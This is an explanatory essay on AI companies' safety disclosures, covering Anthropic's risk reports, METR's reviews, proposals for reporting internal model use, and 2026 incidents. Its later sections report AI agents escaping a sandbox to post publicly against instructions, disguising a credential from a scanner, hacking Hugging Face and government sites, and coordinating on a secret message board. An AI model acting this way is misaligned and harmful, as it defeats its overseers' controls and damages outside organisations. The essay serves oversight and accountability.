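The index is based on what companies publish and how they answer a questionnaire, so a good grade may partly reflect how well a company describes its own work. In the 2025 round, the Future of Life Institute asked whether independent organisations had tested each company's model for dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI answered yes and named several, including METR and the British and American government institutes. xAI answered no. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, also answered yes, but explained that it intended to share its model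 with certain organisations and preferred not to name them. xAI's answer tells an outsider more than Zhipu's, which describes an intention and doesn't identify anyone who could confirm it.

The panel's criticism of the leading companies is easier to check because anyone can compare the companies' published text with older versions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

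### What Anthropic dropped, and what it added

Anthropic's framework used to commit the company to keeping the risks from its own models at acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would determine the pace of development and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

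The argument has some force, but other companies can make it too. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that if several developers measure their risks against those of competitors, standards could fall across the industry without anyone clearly breaking a promise. Anthropic also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Outsiders can't easily tell how confident Anthropic is, so they can't tell when these commitments apply. In April, after questions from readers, the company added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, though this doesn't oblige it to pause.

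Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework sets out the company's own plans next to its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could help create new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic recommends safeguards and security strong enough that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to get round them reliably. Its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model. Readers can now see how far this plan falls short of the recommendation.

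Anthropic also introduced two new kinds of document. One is the roadmap, a list of goals for improving security and safeguards. Anthropic gives the full roadmap to its staff, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and publishes a redacted version. It describes the goals as "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress. By April it had reported meeting two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Because that report is internal, the public cannot verify that it exists or is useful.

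The other new document, the risk report, is probably more important. Unlike a system card, it covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public at the time, plus internal ones it thinks pose significant extra risk. Anthropic has to explain how the models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards relate to each other. It also has to estimate the overall risk and say whether the benefits justify it.

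Risk reports resemble what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. For AI, the argument might be that the model isn't capable of causing the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model is unlikely to try. The evidence an outsider needs depends on the argument. Test results may be enough to show that a weak model can't do something. To accept that safeguards would contain a strong model, an outsider needs evidence of how those safeguards work in practice, and companies publish much less of that.

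According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. It also revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. Someone who had read only Anthropic's safety framework would have known that the company promised to have classifiers, but not that something was wrong with them. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low".

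A company deserves credit for disclosing problems, but disclosure depends on the company finding them and choosing to report them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic, in its 186-page report, several times more or less concedes his objections without changing its conclusions. He also finds it odd that hacking isn't among the main threats the report covers.

Anthropic has revised the framework four times since February. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, about four months before it judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached that level. It said the new threshold better reflected the danger it was worried about. Anthropic publishes old versions and marked-up comparisons for most changes, so readers can at least see the edits.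 Stelling and colleagues had complained that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

### What METR saw

A risk report gives only the company's side of the argument. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's reports, in which it comments on Anthropic's case rather than making its own. The series began with a pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

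For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the report without redactions, a draft of an internal review by another Anthropic team, and samples of data from earlier tests. They could also ask questions, and one of these led Anthropic to find an apparent mistake of its own and revise parts of the report. Anthropic had initially told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, its working notes. Anthropic used those notes as evidence of what the model was doing, and training can make them less reliable. When METR asked for details, which nobody outside would have known to do, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

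METR also wanted to check Anthropic's written assurances by interviewing staff who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's. One volunteer's account is weak evidence about a large company. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into newer models.

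Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. In one exchange, it told METR about methodological problems in a published test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, but readers of the public report had only the original result. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in the report's other experiments.

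### Right conclusion, weak evidence

In the three reviews from October 2025 to May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It was less and less satisfied with the evidence:

| Review | Subject | METR on the conclusion | METR on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | Strong enough overall |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Several supporting claims weak |
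| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Agreed | Inadequate |

The May review covers a different kind of risk, so the reviews don't show a clear trend. But the models were also becoming more capable, which made it harder to argue that they lacked the ability to cause serious harm. In March, METR's two main objections were that the model might behave better in tests because it could tell they were tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic's evidence on those limits came mainly from a small survey of its staff.

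The same survey was central to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, where the company argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company surveyed 16 employees. One question was whether, with modestly better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with this survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have chosen it even if each put the chance at 30%, which would not be a very low risk. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which may have nudged them towards saying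 that it had not.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to ask what they had meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person was clearly answering a different question, but METR thought it more accurate to report one missing answer and fifteen that put the chance below 50%. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, although it had read only summaries of the conversations. However, Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested higher risk, so its questions were likely to shift the result toward lower risk.

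METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, so it issued one review of the report as it stood and another that allowed for the correction. In both, METR objected to the broader argument because even if AI can't fully automate research, it might run all the experiments while people only choose the direction, and progress could still become dangerously fast.

METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because it had done its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it was automating a major field of research. Agreeing on these grounds was reasonable in May, but Anthropic had no such record of public use when it released the model in February, so METR's agreement does not show that Anthropic had good enough evidence at the time.

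Later reviews also came well after the decisions in question. On 20 October, METR published its review of the August report's misalignment section, and on 5 November it published its review of the section on automated research. In April, Anthropic had given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewer. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust did not request a review of the August report. He thought it should request one next time.

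### Redactions and omissions

Anthropic asked METR to judge whether its redactions were reasonable. In the pilot report, these covered details such as how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their data. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the public version. It found the redactions justified on balance, because publishing the details would probably have helped competitors and added little to public understanding. The argument for Opus 4.1 depended partly on how much it differed from Opus 4, so METR persuaded Anthropic to disclose in the final report that it had given METR details of that difference, though the details themselves remained unpublished.

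The March report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but not really intellectual property, and that "public safety and operational security" would have been a better label for the fifth. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These complaints are fairly minor, and the redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

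A company can also leave information out of a report without marking the omission, as a redaction would. In March, METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each item it had shared only in private correspondence, such as the problems with the side-task test. In its May review, METR likewise did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence on which the February section on automated research substantially relied. It did find that Anthropic's summaries of the survey, and of its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, generally matched what the company had told it privately.

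## Models used only inside the company

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports cover particular models, and a company may be using a stronger one by the time a review appears. When METR published its May 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, Anthropic's staff already had a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at MATS Research in Berkeley, says staff had used it widely during the later stages of its development. Anthropic had published a separate risk update on that model in April, but a company that reports only when it releases a model would not have told readers about it.

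Staff can use a new model to write code, run experiments and produce training data for its successor well before any customer sees it. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model is more like a dangerous pathogen, which a laboratory has to secure long before anyone uses it. Thieves might steal the model, employees might misuse it, or the model might pursue unintended goals and sabotage research. A test just before release comes too late to guard against these risks. Withdrawing a model from the public doesn't remove the risk of theft either, because the company still has it.

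Release also helps outsiders notice problems, because customers complain and researchers run their own tests. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that internal use produces no such signals. Regulators cannot reliably find out on their own which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Kwon and Casper also found that American and European rules enacted or proposed in 2025 vary widely in whether they cover internal use.

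### Two OpenAI models in 2026

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The public learned about the same model's failures two months later, from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model, which OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods, kept looking for ways around obstacles that had stopped earlier models.

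In one case, OpenAI gave the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted its results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

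OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access several weeks before telling the public about the failures.

OpenAI has published more dates for GPT-6 Astra. It must have been training the model by late July, because it paused some of that training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, named Astra and said the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. It also said that OpenAI was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)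 reported that people at the Black Hat security conference had heard earlier that week that OpenAI was slowing its research to improve security. OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause on 18 August, after it had ended.

| Event | Long-running model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First use by staff | OpenAI gives no date | OpenAI gives no date; training experiments under way by 20 July |
| First public mention | About May, for its mathematics | By 7 August |
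| Public account of risks | 20 July | 7 August |
| Release | OpenAI announced none with its July account | 3 September |
| System card | OpenAI published none with its July account | 3 September |

Nobody outside OpenAI can fill in the top row with any confidence. Willison (2026), a software blogger, noticed that one of OpenAI's charts shows daily AI use per researcher rising from about $160 in July to roughly $600 in late August. His best guess was that staff got Astra in late July. OpenAI writes in Astra's system card that Astra models had an initial period of restricted use before they became more widely available inside the company as coding agents, but it doesn't give the dates of that period or the number of users.

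The first known Astra experiments took place at least 45 days before the card was published. In that time, OpenAI changed its mind about how dangerous the model was.

### The fifteen questions

Charnock and colleagues want companies to report on their internal use of models whether or not they plan to release them. They define an internally deployed model as one that a company uses for "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes its research, development or operating infrastructure. These tasks include AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining core systems.

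A model counts even if customers can also use it, though Kwon and Casper use the term only for models that nobody outside the company can use. The broader definition makes sense for most of the risks, because even a publicly available model can plant an error in its successor if it edits training code. Charnock and colleagues would call models that only the company can use "unreleased models" and treat the extra difficulty of judging their abilities as a related but separate problem.

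They propose 15 questions in four categories:

| Category | What the company would disclose | Harm an answer might do | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on a few tests of AI research skill; share of internal computing that goes to internal models; where their abilities differ from those of public models | Competitors learn about strategy or a coming model, or speed up their own research | Auditors and regulators learn of model relationships first, the public after a short delay; the public gets a rough summary of computing, or regulators and third parties get it privately |
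| Usage | Which tasks models do; how long they run without human steering; share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how | Competitors copy ways of working; the company gets bad publicity | The public gets a summary of tasks; trusted third parties get details of pipelines and autonomy; perhaps only regulators get the review share |
| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards are in place; how the company stress-tested them; scores on tests of misalignment and of how easy a model is to monitor | Attackers or a misaligned model learn how to evade safeguards | The public gets general methods and redacted accounts; trusted third parties get the specifics through secure channels |
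| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; how it updates its practices; who has access | The company looks careless, or avoids looking for problems it would have to disclose | The public gets a summary; regulators and trusted third parties get details of access and audits |

The trusted third parties would be evaluators such as METR. The proposal mostly sorts kinds of information and doesn't assign each question to a recipient, and Charnock and colleagues let companies decide what to publish until the risks of disclosure are clearer. This is a serious weakness, because a company worried about embarrassment could send nearly everything to the private channels and still claim to follow the proposal.

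Charnock and colleagues usefully treat training methods as safer to publish than monitoring setups, because a company can usually explain how it trains a model to behave well without helping anyone get around a particular monitor. They also share Stelling and colleagues' concern about comparisons with competitors, since a company could use a competitor's weaker published rules as an excuse.

Sharing the test scores would reveal little sensitive information, but the scores may not be very useful. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic is sceptical that such scores can measure how much AI is speeding up AI research, and argues that this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. It gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Charnock and colleagues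 accept that the two tests they suggest may also be close to saturation.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. They prefer a separate document to a new chapter in system cards, because research that doesn't contribute to a particular release might otherwise go unreported. The 90-day limit alone would not have been enough for Astra, since one report could have come out just before the experiments in July and the next after the release in September. Outsiders would therefore depend on the company to decide that a new model was a significant change. Charnock and colleagues mention one possible test, whether the change invalidates the company's last published safety case, but they would still want companies to report new kinds of privileged work even if it doesn't.

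If a company won't answer all 15 questions, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, which safeguards are in place, and how much of the training pipeline is reviewed by people.

### Measuring the share of computing power

The question about computing power is ambiguous. It asks what proportion of internal inference (running a trained model, as opposed to training one) goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. Charnock and colleagues contrast these models with public ones when explaining the question, but their definition also counts a public model as internally deployed if staff use it for research. If staff did all their research with a model that customers can also buy, the company could truthfully answer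 either 0% or 100%.

The question also misses any shift of computing power from customers to research. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of inference capacity. Customers use 900 and staff use 100, including 60 for running unreleased models. A few months later, customers and staff use 500 each, and staff run unreleased models on 300 of theirs. The answer is 60% both times, even though the company has moved two-fifths of its inference capacity from customers to its own research. A more useful question is how much of the company's total computing power, including training, goes to internal work. Charnock and colleagues do say that a shift towards internal use could indicate how fast a company is automating research. They also worry that publishing evidence of such a shift could push competitors to do the same, which is a reasonable argument for telling regulators first.

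They suggest that companies could hide sensitive details by publishing relative figures instead of absolute ones. Some figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show the limits of this. After OpenAI tightened security on 7 August, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, fell by 59.2% in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If A is the allocation to Astra-class models before the change and O is the allocation to the others, then:

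0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so O ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class models therefore accounted for about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. OpenAI doesn't state this share, but competitors can also calculate it from the published figures. Since OpenAI chose to publish those figures, it presumably didn't think this kind of information was too dangerous to release.

The same figures suggest that a share given for a single model can mislead. Total computing power used in these workloads hardly changed, because researchers moved much of their work to other models. Someone who saw only the 59.2% fall might have thought that OpenAI's research had slowed sharply.

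### Counting the changes people review

If a model writes code for its successor, people may want to know whether a person reviews that code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. Companies in this position have an incentive to review less or review faster.

The percentage of changes that people review may not show how thoroughly they review them. Suppose a company's reviewers have 400 hours a week for 1,000 changes to the training pipeline, or 24 minutes for each. AI agents then increase the number of changes to 5,000. If the reviewers still look at every change, they have less than five minutes for each, but the company can still report that people review 100%. If they keep spending 24 minutes on each change they review, the figure falls to 20%. That looks much worse,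 though the reviewers might catch more of the mistakes that matter if they choose the right changes to review.

In the percentage, a spelling correction also counts as much as a change to how the model earns rewards. A reviewer who looks at changes one at a time may miss their combined effect. OpenAI found this with the long-running model, whose individual steps could look acceptable while the whole sequence had a result nobody would have approved.

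Charnock and colleagues partly deal with this by also asking how the company reviews changes, for example whether people do it by hand or with help from AI. They suggest that a later version could track the number of defects reviewers find. That would help, although a low number could mean either good code or careless reviewers. A company could plant errors and report how many its reviewers caught, which would be more informative than either figure.

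The review share seems an odd choice for one of their four priorities. They chose the four partly because answering them should be a small burden on companies, but they say in an appendix that this figure may belong in private summaries to regulators because it could expose gaps in oversight. An attacker could learn almost nothing from a percentage alone about which changes escape review. The company's main risk is probably embarrassment, and the public has a fair claim to know if almost nobody is checking the code.

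### What companies volunteer

OpenAI has published some detailed figures about its own use of AI. It says that by mid-August its agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the human total. This comparison measures how long agents run, not how much useful work they do. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest.

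Here is how OpenAI's posts from July to September on the long-running model, Astra and its research compare with some of the questions in the proposal:

| Question | What OpenAI published | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks do models do? | Mostly code in January; much more technical help and monitoring of training runs by August; very little high-level planning | OpenAI, by classifying its agents' output |
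| How autonomous are they? | People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | OpenAI, using an AI classifier |
| Which safeguards are in place? | Isolation, network restrictions and monitoring, with some detail on response times | OpenAI's own description |
| How did it stress-test them? | It replayed a small set of earlier failures and caught "considerably more" of them, but gave no numbers | OpenAI, which also judged how severe the misses were |
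| Who has access? | "Limited" access to the long-running model, with no number of users | No figure |
| What share of internal inference goes to internal models? | Nothing | No figure |
| What share of training-pipeline changes do people review? | Nothing | No figure |

Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of how it monitored internal coding agents as evidence that companies can publish such information. OpenAI's later *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made the public information on its safeguards much more useful by disclosing what the company's monitoring had covered. The monitoring had focused on internal deployments and training runs of its frontier models, and had not covered all training and inference in which models used tools.

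OpenAI then said that its new monitoring must cover all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers.

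Anthropic has been forthcoming about Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues note that, before releasing the model, the company published benchmark results and reported a large jump in hacking ability. It also said it had set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment before wide internal use, they note. That claim is at least specific, but outsiders would also need to know what test result would have led Anthropic to withhold the model from staff.

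Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. If the figure comes from employees' own estimates, it deserves some suspicion. When METR criticised Anthropic's earlier survey of 16 employees, it cited its own previous research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. The figure of 80% for the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude is also the company's own measurement, and it doesn't show how much of that code a person checked.

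Charnock and colleagues take nearly all their examples of good disclosure from OpenAI and Anthropic. They give no example from xAI, and they cite Google DeepMind for reporting benchmark scores with its releases, though readers can learn little from those scores about how its staff use AI. But Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks from internal use, which METR published in May 2026.

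Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to verify such reports, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement would stay on record and regulators could use it later. This argument is stronger for outright lies than for flattering measurements, and it holds only if someone eventually finds out. California already requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, so its officials may be able to compare the public claims with those summaries.

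## Incidents and employees: what came out by other routes

Outsiders can rarely tell what a system card or risk report leaves out. After an incident, they may be able to find out by comparing what the company had published with what came to light. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had such incidents in 2026.

Four dates matter for each incident: when it happened, when the developer found out, when the affected party or government heard, and when the public did. The gap between the first two depends mostly on how well the developer monitors its models, while the later gaps depend more on how willing it is to report bad news. A developer that discloses an incident three months after it happened may have known the whole time or found out only the day before.

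### Counting the days

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Affected party heard | Public heard | Delay from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (something suspicious), 20 July (the link to Hugging Face) | 20 July, from OpenAI | 16 July (the intrusion), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | 9 days to Hugging Face, 10 to the public |
| OpenAI models access Australian government sites, including a Medicare portal | June | Unclear | 10 September | By 16 November | 72 to 101 days to the government |
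| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | 91 to 120 days to the public |
| Incident involving Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | Unclear | September, when Google confirmed a press report | 93 to 152 days to the public |
| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | Within minutes | Unclear | By 25 September | At most 5 days to the public |

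The ranges allow for incidents that can be dated only to a month. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in July, which concerned Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The June date for Australia comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from the government's websites.

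OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident quickly once it understood what had happened, but Hugging Face had already discovered and announced the intrusion. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face and told the company on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had caught the intrusion and shut it down days earlier, KQED reported, and had announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible.

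The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, however, says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two versions. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some login credentials revoked, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. So OpenAI probably noticed a problem on its own but needed Hugging Face's help to find out what it was.

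### The earlier warnings

The same episode looks much slower when measured from the first warnings. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to a hacking test, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after a second alarm, they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

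OpenAI told the public about this in stages. Its first post, on 21 July, dealt with the attack itself. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, it disclosed that the agents had coordinated on a secret message board. It published its full technical report on 26 August, 60 days after the June alarm. The missed warnings made headlines only after that, as in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained that the agents' campaign had been more sprawling than OpenAI had disclosed.

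Some OpenAI staff knew in June that agents were misbehaving, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. It concedes, with hindsight, that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so outsiders have only OpenAI's word for much of this.

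### In the companies' defence

Some of these delays may be more reasonable than they look. Investigators need time to work out what hundreds of agents did. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions over five days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A company that publishes in the first week may get important facts wrong, or describe a software flaw before anyone has fixed it. OpenAI reported one such flaw privately to the software's maker on 6 July, which is normal practice in computer security.

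Several disclosures were also voluntary. Anthropic announced its breaches nine days after OpenAI announced its own. OpenAI's openness may have prompted others to check their tests, though the timing could be a coincidence. By early October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised access connected with its systems, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). It added that a notification does not always mean that its models reached confidential information. Companies may well make fewer disclosures if critics punish every one.

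This defence justifies a slow public report better than a slow warning to the victim, because an organisation can change its passwords before an investigation is finished. Australia's government waited at least ten weeks for a warning. OpenAI may have found the June access only during the wider review of its models' activity after the Hugging Face attack, in which case the main failure was in its monitoring. If it knew in June or July, it withheld this from the government for most of the summer.

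The table also includes only incidents that became public. California's complaint cites 27 incidents reported publicly and more than 80 acknowledged to investigators. If both figures count the same kind of event, most of the incidents, at least 53, had not become public by 16 November, and any average delay calculated from the known cases is too short.

The 80 cases are ones that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial. The state says it can't tell because OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CBS News quotes OpenAI as saying it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's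 office and will continue to. So even an investigator with legal powers may know how many incidents there were without knowing what happened in most of them.

The incident of 20 September suggests that OpenAI's detection has improved. The state alleges that OpenAI noticed the agent's behaviour within minutes, but that the training run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours. In late October, OpenAI said that it had replayed the July events and that its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built those monitors after it knew what the attack looked like, so a different kind of attack would be a harder test.

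### What a careful reader could have known

California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". This is at least arguable for OpenAI, which had the warnings of May and June. A member of the public who had read everything OpenAI published had much less information from which to foresee the attack.

System cards could not have helped much. Developers issue them with releases, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but without the safeguards in the customer version, because OpenAI switches these off to measure what a model can do. A reader who knew this could have worked out that safety during testing depended on the sandbox and the monitoring, but would have needed to know how OpenAI ran its tests day to day to judge either one.

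Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, compared the Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. The Preparedness Framework applies to models used inside the company and commits OpenAI to working with outside testers. The Frontier Governance Framework applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally, and says only that the company "may" seek outside testers' input. A reader of both might reasonably have wondered how firmly OpenAI's promises applied to a prototype.

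OpenAI had also publicly stressed the importance of monitoring AI systems used internally. It later acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this ..." Nobody could have learned that from its earlier statements, so a reader who relied on them would have been less worried than the facts justified.

OpenAI's account of how its long-running model had got out of its sandbox was the best public warning, but it came after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published it on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended and the same day it connected the attack to its own models. If it had published the account several weeks earlier, when it restored staff access to the model, outsiders would probably have known before the attack that models could get out of OpenAI's sandboxes.

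The public documents have the same gap in the Australian case, because a reader could not have used a description of what a model can do to find out which websites its agents were visiting in June.

Anthropic's readers had a little more information. Before its first breaches in April, Anthropic had rated the risk of sabotage by its models as very low, and METR agreed. The rating concerned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe, and breaking into three organisations during badly configured tests falls far short of that. The breaches therefore don't prove the rating wrong, but they show that a reader can't take "very low risk" to mean that nothing serious will go wrong. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it reported a large jump in hacking ability. A careful reader could have guessed from this that a mistake in a hacking test might hurt somebody outside the company, but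 couldn't have known that Anthropic was making such mistakes.

Google had given readers less to work with, since its brief report on Gemini 3 Pro left out the results of tests it named.

In each case the weak point was the company's practice: how it set up its tests, whether the monitoring was on, and what staff did when an alarm went off. System cards and frameworks contain little about these practices, but employees see them every day.

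### Employees as a source

In a letter of 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter cites The New York Times for this, so the letter's account is secondhand at best. The lawmakers add that OpenAI didn't mention the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter on 31 August.

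If the report is accurate, executives heard about the weakness before any customer, regulator or evaluator did, and the public heard months after the attack. Other employees have spoken more generally. One at OpenAI said "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain. David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety systems team, resigned in September and criticised the company's optimism in The Atlantic. Public resignations attract attention, but outsiders usually can't check alarming statements without the details that employees have agreed to keep secret.

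Most companies require confidentiality agreements, with good reason, since they keep staff from passing secrets such as a model's design to competitors. But an agreement can also restrict criticism. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Later that year, Anthropic promised in its safety framework that it would not use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

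California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, overrides some of these agreements. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from making certain reports or punish them for doing so. They may report to the state attorney general, to a federal authority, to a manager with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

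- the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage;
- the company has broken the law's rules on transparency.

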